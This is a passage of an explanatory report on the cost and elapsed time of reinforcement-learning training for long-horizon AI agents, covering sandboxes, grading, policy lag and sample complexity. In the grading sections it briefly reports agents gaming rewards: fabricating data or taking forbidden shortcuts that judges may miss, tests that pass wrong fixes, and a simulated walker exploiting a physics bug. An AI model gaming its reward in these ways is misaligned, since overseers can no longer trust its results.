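| Start-up and reset | Once per episode | No |
| Grading | Once per episode, though larger projects take longer to test | No |

At Amazon, start-up took a median of 17.4 seconds when a machine first had to download the task's files, and 4.1 seconds when it already had them. Restoring a sandbox from a snapshot can take less than half a second, according to *Readie* (2026). These savings matter most for short episodes. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the delay on each action becomes more important in longer ones. A 17-second start is about 0.1% of a five-hour episode, but a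 one-second delay on each of 1,000 actions adds about 17 minutes.

Amazon also tried starting the grading sandboxes in advance. The median wait fell from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 seconds, but the runs reserved 2.46 times as much processor time, and training showed no clear speedup after the first update.

Reusing a sandbox avoids starting a new one, but the reset must cover more than the project's files, because a test run can also change installed packages or leave programs running. Yan and colleagues checked for such changes after grading. They needed a fresh sandbox in only 8 of 64,199 checks on SWE-bench Verified, but in 23.7% of checks on another set of software tasks.

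### Paying for idle sandboxes

Amazon's sandboxes spent 74% to 91% of their time waiting for the model. On average, they used 10.5% of the processor capacity and 1.9% of the memory reserved for them. How the time is divided varies between setups. In the 144 coding tasks that *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured, tool calls and start-up took 55% to 60% of the total time.

To cut costs, a developer could pause sandboxes between tool calls. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) estimates that an ideal system would cost a third as much as sandboxes that are always on. The real reduction would be smaller, because saving and restoring a sandbox also costs money and agents call tools often. A developer could also put more sandboxes on each machine than it could support at full load. The main risk is running out of memory, since *AgentCgroup* recorded peaks in memory use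 of up to 15.4 times the average.

Yan and colleagues estimate that, at list prices, their sandboxes cost 1.7% to 4.0% as much as the GPUs. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared September 2026 prices for a sandbox with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory. Commercial services charged $0.20 to $0.84 an hour, while a pool of rented servers cost about $0.10. For a 70-hour training run with room for 252 sandboxes, the total would be $1,700 with the pool and $3,500 to $14,700 with the services. The run used a server with eight GPUs, which would cost about $11,200 at the list price in Amazon's estimate, less than the most expensive sandboxes.

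Those totals apply only if the developer reserves every sandbox's full resources throughout. Liu and colleagues paid almost nothing extra because they ran the sandboxes on spare processors in the GPU server. In a ten-minute trial with more than 200 episodes at once, the sandboxes used at most about 50 processor cores. Reserving four virtual processors for each of 252 sandboxes would have required 1,008 virtual processors.

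The environment's share of the cost also depends on the number of sandboxes per GPU. Amazon's runs averaged three or four, while the *Arctic-SWE* run had room for more than 30. Long episodes tend to reduce this number because their KV caches fill the GPUs' memory. Each sandbox stays open longer, but fewer are open at once, so the environment's share of the cost falls.

Demand for CPUs is rising nonetheless. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* reports that agents have contributed to a CPU shortage and price rises at Intel and AMD. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026) argues that data centres need new racks of CPU servers for agents, though AMD sells those CPUs. Both discuss agents in general, not just training. Amazon's training runs reserved about seven virtual CPUs per GPU but kept less than one of them busy.

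### Running thousands of environments at once

The Chinese company Meituan ran up to 32,000 environments at once on about 400 machines with thousands of AI chips, or about 80 environments per machine, according to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026). The program coordinating the environments did only a little work for each interaction, but the combined work overloaded the machine it ran on. Meituan divided the coordination among many controllers and placed environments wherever processors were idle.

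Demand for sandboxes also comes in bursts. Amazon created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. One group of runs averaged 1.8 new sandboxes a second but reached 132 a second when two runs started together.

Slow environments also waste GPU time if the model has to wait for them. *ROLL Flash* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) let the GPUs continue with whichever episodes were ready while others waited for a tool. This reduced a training run on software tasks from 10.22 hours to 8.32. Allowing generation to continue during updates reduced it to 6.09 hours, but introduced some policy lag.

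Overlapping speeds up training more when the waits vary more. In a simulation with an average wait of 10 seconds, overlapping made training 2.46 times as fast when the standard deviation was 10 seconds, but only 1.16 times as fast when the standard deviation was 1 second.

Lu and colleagues cut the time to 5.65 hours by running 153 environments and moving on once 128 episodes had finished. Running about 20% more environments saved 7% of the time, which is worthwhile when sandboxes are cheap but less so when each unfinished episode has taken hours of GPU work.

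### Failed environments and false rewards

In three groups of Amazon's runs, between 0.3% and 8.8% of attempts to start an agent hit a sandbox failure. In a fourth group, 30.5% of attempts failed to obtain a sandbox, because 12 of the 39 runs had serious problems and kept retrying. Liu and colleagues lost 0.13% and 0.14% of episodes to sandbox errors in two runs, and 7.7% in a third.

If a crash counts as a failed attempt, training discourages actions that may have been sound. Upstage removed crashed attempts when it trained Solar Open 2. If more than half of a group remained, it duplicated some of the valid attempts to restore the group's size. Otherwise it discarded the group. For example, if five of eight attempts were valid, three of them would appear twice. The duplicates add no information, and the developer has still paid for eight attempts.

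Some failures are harder to notice because nothing crashes. Meituan found that an inconsistent database could make an environment reject a correct solution. It therefore added each tool only after everything the tool depended on was in place.

Longer episodes are more likely to crash partway through, but they are no more likely to fail during sandbox creation, which is when nearly all the failures happened in the Amazon group with a 91.2% success rate. If a sandbox had a 1% chance of crashing each hour, about 10% of ten-hour episodes would fail, and 63% of 100-hour episodes. At 100 hours, a developer following Upstage's rule would discard about seven-eighths of its eight-episode groups. Regular backups would prevent most of this loss, but they have to include the agent's files and running programs as well as the model's history.

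### Four ways to grade an episode

Unit tests are the cheapest way to grade software tasks, but they still take time. Amazon allowed up to 30 minutes per test run. Yan and colleagues traced what was holding up each update and found that running the tests accounted for 8% to 11% of the total time with one set of tests and 38% with two.

Making the tests reliable is a separate cost. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 tasks whose tests rejected the original code and accepted the correct fix. In 30% of them, the tests also accepted a plausible but wrong fix. They found these cases by having a model write wrong fixes and run the tests on them. Each task needs this check only once. Training with stronger tests improved the agent's performance on new tasks. Testing conditions also changed the results for 15 of 500 correct solutions at Amazon, 11 of them when the sandbox had no internet access.

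**Training runs** are a much more expensive way to grade. If an agent's task is to improve a method for training models, the grader may have to train a model with that method. If each run takes one GPU an hour, grading the 512 episodes in an update would take 512 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at $20 per GPU-hour. Smaller test runs cost less, but the method that works best in a small run may not work best at full size.

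**Model judges** can grade work that a program can't check, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. The computation they need depends on how much they read. A judge as large as the agent's model can read the full transcript in one forward pass, which adds about a quarter to the computation for generating the episode and learning from it. Three judges add about three quarters. Reading only the finished work takes less computation, but the judge may miss invented data or forbidden shortcuts. For office tasks, Upstage checked criteria with programs where possible and used a model judge for the rest.

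**Human experts** are too expensive to grade every episode. If an expert charged $100 for the hour it took to grade each one, an update with 512 episodes would cost $51,200, and a thousand updates would cost $51 million. Developers can instead pay experts once per task to write a rubric. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for grading medical answers. Rubrics work less well for a long research project, where the best result may be one the experts didn't anticipate.

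### Simulated time and physical time

A simulation can run faster than the activity it represents. A simulated business can skip the days between orders, and faster processors can speed up a simulated robot. Tasks on real websites can't be sped up as much. They can last several hours and need a stable browser connection throughout, as Patel and AJ note.

Laboratory and factory work is harder still to speed up. Some physical processes, such as changing a furnace's temperature, are quick, but biological experiments and chip manufacturing can only go so fast. If growing cells takes two weeks, an episode with five such experiments in sequence takes ten weeks. Running eight attempts in parallel requires eight sets of cells and enough equipment for them all, and cheaper computation does not reduce that cost.

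A simulation avoids the wait, but it has to be accurate. Patel and AJ describe an agent that was meant to learn to walk in a physics simulation but instead found a software fault that let it move without taking steps.

### When the environment costs more than the model

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, combined the costs of the model and its environment in one formula:

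$$\text{total cost} \propto (N+N_e)\,E$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the model, $E$ is the number of interactions with the environment, and $N_e$ is the number of weights in a model that would cost as much per interaction as the environment does. The environment costs more than the model when $N_e$ is greater than $N$.

For the earlier model with 64 billion weights, we count each turn as one interaction and assume about 2,000 tokens per turn. Generating and learning from this text takes about 10¹⁵ operations, excluding attention. A GPU that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs five seconds for this, which costs about $0.028 if the GPU costs $20 an hour. We assume the sandbox costs $0.20 an hour.

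| Environment activity in each turn | Environment cost per turn | $N_e$ | Environment's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox open for 30 seconds | $0.0017 | 4 billion | 6% |
| Ten-minute test run in the sandbox | $0.033 | 77 billion | 55% |
| Ten-minute training run on one GPU | $3.33 | 7.7 trillion | 99% |

The environment starts to cost more than the model when the sandbox stays open for a little over eight minutes per turn. Doubling the number of turns doubles both costs, so the environment's share of the total stays the same. That share rises if each turn keeps the sandbox open longer, for example because a larger project takes longer to build and test. The total cost then grows faster than the number of turns.

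Hilton and colleagues concluded that it is usually inefficient to train a model that is much cheaper to run than its environment. In the last row of the table, doubling the model's size would raise the total cost by less than 1%, so it would save money even if the larger model needed only slightly fewer turns to learn. In the first row, doubling the size would raise the cost by 94%. They derived the rule for models trained from scratch, mostly on games, and it may not apply in the same form to pretrained language models. But the costs in the table don't depend on how the model learns, so smaller models and more efficient attention still save little when the environment accounts for 99% of the total cost.

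## Elapsed time as a limit on training

A training run may take too long even if the developer can afford every episode, because adding chips does little to shorten a single episode.

Suppose an update needs 512 episodes of eight hours each. Hardware that can run 64 episodes at a time needs 64 hours to generate them. Hardware that can run all 512 at once needs eight hours, and ten times as much hardware still needs eight hours. Splitting the model across more GPUs makes each token somewhat faster to generate, but the GPUs then have to exchange more data. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training system from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, reports that using idle machines for the slowest attempts often helps little and can even make those attempts slower.

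### A floor on elapsed time

If every update waits for its batch, 1,000 updates with eight-hour episodes take 8,000 hours, or 333 days. Updating on episodes as they arrive shortens this. If training can use data up to $K$ updates old, the model can receive $K$ updates in the time one episode takes. For $U$ updates and episodes that last $D$, this gives

$$\text{elapsed time} \ge \frac{U \times D}{K}$$

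With a policy lag of up to eight updates, eight-hour episodes allow one update an hour, and 1,000 updates take about 42 days. Month-long episodes allow one update every 3.75 days, so 1,000 updates take more than ten years.

The shorter run needs more hardware, because the developer must keep 4,096 episodes running at once to deliver 512 eight-hour episodes every hour. The total number of episodes stays the same, so the developer uses eight times as many chips for an eighth of the time. The formula gives a minimum because it leaves out the update and any time finished episodes spend in a queue.

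### Slow episodes

Episodes in a batch vary widely in length, and the batch isn't complete until the slowest one finishes. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DORA* that the longest 1% of responses in Meituan's training were more than ten times as long as the median. If one episode in 100 is that slow, a batch of 512 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one.

According to Hu and colleagues, rollout takes 50% to 80% of the time in each training step. In three workloads at Moonshot, it took 63% to 87%. In one of them, a few very long responses took up nearly half of the rollout time while most of the hardware was underused. *PEARL* (2026) reports a similar share for agents. Rollout took 81.8% of the time in a run on software tasks, even with four times as many GPUs for rollout as for training.

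### Faster generation with current data

Speculative decoding reduces the time an individual episode takes. A fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. This leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. When GPUs have spare capacity, checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one.

Seer guesses upcoming text from other attempts at the same task, which often repeat the same phrases, and generates text up to 1.3 times as fast. Xu and colleagues measured a 1.4-fold speedup for agents when the GPUs were lightly loaded, but warn that checking the guesses can slow generation under heavy load. The technique therefore works best near the end of a batch, when only the slow episodes remain and the GPUs have capacity to spare.

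Seer also uses one early attempt at each task to predict how long the others will take, then starts the long ones first. It splits attempts into chunks that can move between machines as memory fills up. Together these methods raised throughput by 44% to 104% and cut the delay from the slowest attempts by 72% to 94%, without using stale data. But a batch still can't finish until its longest attempt does.

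### Continuing an episode under a newer model

*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used partial rollouts, in which the system saves unfinished attempts and continues them in a later round. *APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this on mathematics problems. To collect 256 responses, the system starts 512 and stops once 256 have finished. It updates the model on those and saves the rest. The next round resumes the saved responses first, using the updated model.

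This raised throughput by 22.5% on average and by 49.5% at most. In a typical round, about 40% of the tokens came from an older version of the model, though no response spanned more than five versions. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on average, but individual comparisons ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 12.8. The models were small and their responses were at most tens of thousands of tokens long, so the results may not carry over to agents that work for hours.

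Each model update also requires more computation when episodes are long. After an update, the KV cache no longer matches the weights, and systems such as Upstage's recompute it for every unfinished episode. If eight updates are evenly spaced over an episode, the seven that fall before its end require the model to reprocess 1/8, 2/8, ..., 7/8 of the history, a total of 3.5 times the episode's length. Excluding attention, generating an episode and learning from it takes about as much computation as four forward passes, so recomputing the cache would add almost 90%. Compaction reduces this, because only the current context needs a cache.

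DORA avoids the recomputation by keeping several versions of the model running, so that each episode finishes under the version that started it. It trained up to 2.12 times as fast as a system that waited for every batch, and the model learned equally well. However, DORA limits how many versions can run at once. It can't retire the oldest version until all its episodes have finished, so a very slow episode can still hold up training.

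### Fully asynchronous training

In fully asynchronous training, one group of GPUs generates episodes continuously, and another updates the model whenever enough episodes have finished. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models whose developers used this method to train them as agents. For some other skills, the developers limited the policy lag to one update.

Short episodes finish first and can dominate the early batches. According to *LoongSage* (2026), one slow episode can block the queue under a strict limit on lag, but without a limit, training is skewed towards short episodes. To counter this, Upstage generates several batches' worth of episodes before the first update. It then fills each batch with episodes from across the range of lengths, taking the oldest of each length first.

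Upstage also records which version of the model generated each token. A token is "fresh" if the model has had no more than a set number of updates since generating it. The system uses an episode only if a large enough share of its tokens are fresh, and it leaves stale tokens out of the update. This keeps long episodes that a simpler rule would throw away.

Leaving out stale tokens removes the beginning of the episode from training. Suppose tokens are left out once they are more than eight updates old, and the model is updated 16 times during an episode. If the agent writes at a steady pace, the first half of its work is left out. In a long project, that half may include the choice of approach, so the agent would get little training in making plans and would mostly be trained to carry them out.

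*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on episodes that last hours. It describes a system at Alibaba that moves GPUs between generating episodes and training as demand changes. The team used the system to train Qwen 3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, to build software projects from written specifications. On 61% of the tasks, the slowest attempt took at least four hours.

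The run completed 48 updates in 75.4 hours, and the model's score on a test of such projects rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. The same number of updates took 134.6 hours with a fixed division of GPUs, and 91.5 hours when all the GPUs switched between the two jobs together. At about 1.6 hours per update, 1,000 updates would take 65 days. Wang and colleagues kept the average lag at 1 to 1.5 updates with a smaller model, whose attempts averaged 1.9 hours. Training on hours-long episodes is therefore already practical, at least for a company with this much hardware.

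### Correcting for policy lag

The policy gradient calls for an average over episodes from the current model. In older data, some actions appear more often than the current model would choose them, and others less often. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each action's effect on the update by

$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that generated the action. If that version chose it with a probability of 0.2 and the current model would choose it with a probability of 0.3, the action counts 1.5 times.

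An exact correction for a whole episode multiplies the ratios of all its tokens, which is impractical for long episodes. If each of the 17,800 tokens in the earlier bug-fix example had a ratio of 1.001, the product would be about 50 million. Developers usually weight each token by its own ratio, which is much less noisy but does not account for how earlier actions changed the situations the agent reached.

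Even so, a few large weights can dominate an update. Suppose five samples out of 500 have a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 1. The standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. By this measure, the batch is equivalent to only about 43 equally weighted samples. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) recommends basing the size of each update on the effective sample size.

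In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) leave out tokens whose ratio is too far from 1. In their coding runs, they kept only tokens with ratios between 0.2 and 4. Training with ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 asynchronous updates, but stayed stable with this correction. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), an AI agent spent ten days reproducing both results at two model sizes.

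Hou and colleagues also reduced the lag itself. GRPO can't use a finished attempt until the rest of its group finishes, so the data ages while it waits. They instead had the model make one attempt per task and used a value model to estimate the expected reward. Training was stable for about 1,000 updates and raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for the corrected GRPO.

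### How much lag training tolerates

Taylor and Taylor report that a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable in their own training, but they don't present this as a general limit. Controlled experiments show that the acceptable lag depends on how much each update changes the model.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small models on mathematics using ordinary GRPO, without extra corrections for stale data. They varied the number of updates before the generating model received new weights, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The table gives their results, which were the same for models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

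| Updates before new weights | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Collapsed at update 32 | Collapsed at 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | Collapsed at 32 | Collapsed at 64 | Collapsed at 160 | Stable |
| 32 | Collapsed at 32 | Collapsed at 64 | Collapsed at 160 | Collapsed at 320 |

Doubling the interval roughly halved the highest stable learning rate. This weakens the case for allowing more lag to save time. If halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates needed, $U$ rises as fast as $K$, and the minimum elapsed time stays the same. The 42-day calculation assumes that the model still needs only 1,000 updates when the data is eight updates old.

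Stale data can also slow learning without causing a collapse. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with different limits on lag. Higher limits slowed early progress, most clearly when the limit was eight updates. Part of the lag built up while finished episodes waited in a queue. The team discarded surplus episodes and matched the performance of training without lag, using 47.1% less GPU time. Discarding episodes makes less sense when each one takes hours to generate.

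Some newer methods tolerate far more lag. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reused batches of mathematics answers for 8 to 128 updates, and the accuracy of its 1.7-billion-parameter model stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) used a different kind of training, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. Its agent for a simulated shopping site reached 66.4% when half of the data was between one and 128 updates old, compared with 72.7% without lag.

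By contrast, *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traced collapse to tokens from below-average attempts that the current model had already become much less likely to write. Training became unstable when updates lowered the probability of those tokens even further, but the rest of the stale data was still useful. Eight updates is therefore a reasonable working figure for current practice, and better corrections may raise it. Nobody has yet shown that training a large model on tasks that take hours can tolerate 128 updates.

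### The nine-month limit

A training run can also be too long to be worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The estimate follows from a simple trade-off. For a fixed finishing date, a run of length $d$ has to start $d$ years earlier, with less efficient technology. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate $g$, the useful training is proportional to

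$$d\,e^{-gd}$$

which is highest when $d=1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Then $g=\ln 3+\ln 1.35\approx 1.40$, and $1/g$ is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be only 4.6 months. The limit is softer for reinforcement learning, because a developer can add new chips or adopt some better methods partway through.

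| Length of one episode | 1,000 updates, waiting for each batch | Lag of up to 8 updates | Lag of up to 128 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 333 days | 42 days | 2.6 days |
| 1 week | 19 years | 2.4 years | 55 days |
| 30 days | 82 years | 10 years | 234 days |

With eight updates of lag, training on even week-long episodes exceeds the nine-month limit. A developer could make fewer, larger updates, as in the 48-update Qwen run, but it is unclear how much 48 updates would improve a model on much harder tasks. A value model could also provide a training signal before an episode ends, but the agent might then be trained on the value model's wrong predictions.

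Long episodes also slow down research. A researcher who changes the reward has to wait for new episodes to learn whether the change helped, and some problems take many updates to appear. In Song and colleagues' experiments, lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse, which came as late as update 320. With eight-hour episodes and one update an hour, a collapse at update 320 would come after 13 days. With month-long episodes and one update every 3.75 days, it would come after more than three years.

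But these episode lengths are in agent time. If agents work five times as fast as people, as assumed earlier, a project that takes a person a working month of 167 hours takes an agent about 33 hours. With a lag of eight, 1,000 updates on such projects would take about 174 days, within the nine-month limit. The longest tasks that fit would take a person about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach that length in late 2027.

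Without any lag, the longest tasks that fit would take a person about 31 hours, only slightly more than the current time horizon. Developers who want to train on complete tasks at the limit of their models' ability will therefore soon need asynchronous methods, unless they can manage with far fewer updates. Tasks that depend on laboratory experiments benefit little from this speed advantage.

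## Whether longer tasks need more episodes

Training compute grows faster than task length if longer tasks also take more episodes to learn. Theorists have proved that length alone need not raise the number of episodes much, but their proofs cover only problems far simpler than the ones language models face. Experiments that vary length directly suggest that a task ten times as long takes anywhere from the same number of episodes to about 400 times as many.

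### The 2018 conjecture and its refutation

The number of episodes needed to reach a given level of performance is called the sample complexity. In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that it must grow polynomially with the number of steps in an episode, and probably in direct proportion. To compare long and short tasks fairly, they capped the total reward at 1 for episodes of any length, a condition that a pass-or-fail reward meets.

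The conjecture was about "tabular" problems, which are small enough to list every state and action in a table. An example is a machine with ten states and two buttons, where each button moves the machine to another state with some fixed probability.

The conjecture turned out to be false, as Wang, Du and colleagues proved in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). Leaving out some smaller factors, their algorithm needs at most about

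$$\frac{|S|^5\,|A|^4\,\log^3 H}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes. Here $|S|$ is the number of states, $|A|$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode. The agent's average reward comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 raises this limit by a factor of only 3.4.

The algorithm needs so few episodes because it reuses data from earlier ones. Whenever the agent presses a button, the algorithm records which state came next. It can then simulate an episode for an untried strategy by looking up a recorded result for each button press. A longer episode provides more of these records, which makes up for having more steps to plan.

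Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a method for which the number of episodes needed does not depend on the length of the task. That number instead grows exponentially with the number of states. For the ten-state machine it would be at least about 10¹³, even with the most favourable constant in the exponent. If the agent can restart from any state it chooses, the growth is only polynomial.

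### Why the proofs do not settle the matter for language models

These proofs rely on the agent returning to the same few states many times. A language model's state is everything in its context, and it almost never sees exactly the same context twice. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ different sequences. The number of possible states grows exponentially with length, so a limit that depends on the fifth power of that number is useless, however slowly the rest of the formula grows.

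The 2020 algorithm is also impractical. The number of strategies it compares is $H/\varepsilon$ raised to a power that increases with the number of states and actions. Even if that power were only 20, a task with 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$ would require comparing 10⁸⁰ strategies.

The largest difference is in how the agent explores. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and any wrong choice leads to a visible dead end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. A systematic explorer needs at most 20 failures, because each dead end rules out one choice. GRPO doesn't rule out choices this way. In nearly every group of random attempts, all of them would fail, so the agent would learn almost nothing.

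Pretraining makes the problem much easier. A model with a 90% chance of making the right choice at each step would solve the 20-step task in 12% of attempts. The number of episodes a language model needs therefore depends heavily on how often it succeeds before reinforcement learning begins, which the tabular proofs do not account for.

### Whether a single final reward costs more

Long tasks usually reward an agent only for the outcome, which may mean it needs more episodes than if it were rewarded at each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares the two kinds of reward for an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It shows that if the recorded episodes have good coverage, outcome rewards are enough, and the number of episodes needed increases by at most a polynomial factor in the episode length.

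Coverage means that the records contain enough examples of the situations and actions a good agent would need. Suppose a task has ten stages with two approaches at each, and the agents in the records chose at random. Only one episode in 1,024 uses the better approach at every stage, but the better approach at any given stage appears in half the episodes. If the stages don't affect each other and the total score is the sum of the stage scores, the records cover the individual decisions well, and comparing many totals shows which approach is better at each stage. Jia and colleagues' method does this by fitting step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then trains on the fitted rewards.

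This changes if one mistake ruins the whole task. The share of recorded episodes that reach a stage without a mistake then halves with each extra stage. Only one in 512 reaches the tenth stage, so the records contain little about what to do there.

Language models have a similar difficulty even when mistakes are less serious. Because the state includes the whole history, covering the situations near the end of an episode means covering whole episodes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for a common method of training language models on human preferences. A model can generalise between similar histories, which may help a great deal in practice, but the proof does not quantify the benefit.

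Growth that is at most polynomial can still be steep. In Jia and colleagues' guarantee, the number of episodes needed to keep the error from the fitted rewards fixed grows with the cube of the episode length, so a task ten times longer could require 1,000 times as many episodes with the same coverage. This is an upper limit on what the method needs, and they leave open whether a better analysis could lower it.

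*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to agents that collect their own data, as language models do in training. With good coverage, the guarantee for outcome rewards requires more episodes than the one for step rewards, by a factor roughly equal to the episode length. The paper's algorithm has to estimate the rewards and plan its exploration together. An agent that first fits step rewards and then explores may never visit the states that would correct its mistakes, and in the worst case it never learns the task.

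The number of episodes needed can grow exponentially when a guarantee relies on a simple formula for the rewards instead of on coverage. Chen and colleagues constructed two-step tasks in which the reward depends on $d$ numbers that the agent has to learn. If the agent sees a reward at each step, the number of episodes grows roughly as $d^2$. If it sees only the total, the number grows exponentially in $d$, because the task becomes as hard as a search in which nearly all guesses earn the same reward. Every episode has two steps, so episode length doesn't explain this gap. Some tasks, even short ones, are far harder to learn from outcome rewards than from rewards at each step.

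### Hilton's measurement and the noise in the update

Hilton and colleagues also measured the effect of horizon in their study comparing the costs of models and environments. They trained agents to label handwritten digits and varied the horizon, meaning how far into the future rewards counted towards each action. The number of interactions needed was a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon.

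The noise in the policy gradient explains this pattern. Suppose that training credits each action with its own reward $r_0$ and the next $h-1$ rewards, minus their expected total. For any one weight in the model, let $z$ be the gradient of the action's log probability. The action's contribution to the update is then

$$z\left[(r_0-\mu_0)+\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}(r_k-\mu_k)\right]$$

where each $\mu$ is an expected reward. If the timesteps are independent, the action affects only $r_0$, and the later rewards add nothing but noise. The variance of the contribution is

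$$V_0+(h-1)\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]$$

where $V_0$ is the variance from the action's own reward and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each later reward. Averaging over more interactions reduces the noise in proportion to their number. The number needed for a given precision is therefore $a+ch$, where $a$ and $c$ are constants.

Cotra's formula had no constant term, so it probably overstated how much the data requirement grows with the horizon. If an episode lasts $h$ interactions, the number of episodes needed is $a/h+c$, which falls towards $c$ as episodes get longer.

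But this depends on what the agent learns from each step. In the digit task, every step practises the same skill, so an episode with ten times as many steps gives ten times as much practice, which makes up for the extra noise. If a task of $h$ steps instead requires a different skill at each step, an episode gives only one chance to practise each skill, while the noise still grows with $h$. The number of episodes then has to rise in proportion to $h$, and the number of interactions in proportion to $h^2$.

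Real projects fall in between. A software agent reads files and runs tests hundreds of times, but may choose the overall design only once. By this reasoning, longer projects should require more episodes for learning rare decisions but not for learning routine skills.

The assumption of independent timesteps also fails for most agent tasks, where a bad decision changes everything that follows. Zhang notes that the noise in the policy gradient depends on how varied the model's episodes are, how correlated the updates from different actions are, and what baseline training subtracts from the reward. So no single multiplier based on length applies to every task. A value model that predicts later rewards well would remove much of the noise.

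### Sudoku with more empty cells

In most benchmarks, longer tasks are also harder in other ways. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses puzzles that have the same rules and require the same reasoning but take different numbers of moves. Its Sudoku puzzles vary in the number of empty cells. It also uses Rush Hour, in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a blocked car.

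Length alone destabilised training. According to WisPaper's summary of the study, *The Hidden Wall* (2026), models improved steadily on the shorter puzzles, but their performance collapsed on puzzles with about 20 to 30 empty cells. Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of finding successful sequences of moves and working out which moves mattered.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two remedies. One lets the agent make several moves in one turn, such as filling three cells at once. This worked better when the model could choose how many moves to make than when the number was fixed. The other divides the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block, and rewards the agent for each. Both remedies also helped with web navigation.

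Combining moves helps, which suggests that the number of turns matters as well as the number of decisions. If the model filled each cell with the same accuracy, filling three cells in one turn would not change its chance of completing the puzzle. Fewer turns may improve accuracy by keeping the history shorter, or make it easier to connect a move to the result during training.

With these remedies, models trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could also solve puzzles with 45. WisPaper attributes this to higher accuracy on each move. But the models did not learn to solve puzzles that required a technique missing from their training.

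The study gives strong evidence that task length alone can cause training problems, but it doesn't establish how many more episodes a longer task needs. A run that collapses may never reach the target. The main model had only 1.7 billion parameters (labindex, *horizon length*), and further checks used a model with 4 billion. The longest puzzles took about 45 moves, fewer than the 60 turns of an ordinary software episode.

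Larger models have trained successfully on much longer episodes, as in Alibaba's run with Qwen 3.8, so the collapse in Sudoku does not reflect a general limit on the number of steps. Qwen 3.8 scored above 50% on a test of similar tasks before the run, so it probably had many successful attempts to learn from.

The effect of task length also depends on the training method. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. When trained with a version of GRPO, the agent gradually used more turns than necessary. When trained with the paper's own method, which tries small random changes to the model's weights, it stayed close to the shortest solution. Some of the trouble with longer puzzles may be specific to GRPO.

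### Logic problems with longer proofs

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how the amount of training needed grows with task length. It uses computer-generated logic problems in which the model reads a list of facts and rules and has to decide which of four statements follows from them. The depth of a problem is the number of steps in the longest chain of its proof. The model is rewarded only for its final answer.

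They trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately for each maximum depth and counted the updates it needed to reach 90% accuracy. Each update used eight attempts at each of 256 problems, so this is also a count of episodes. The number of updates followed

$$T\propto D^{\gamma}$$

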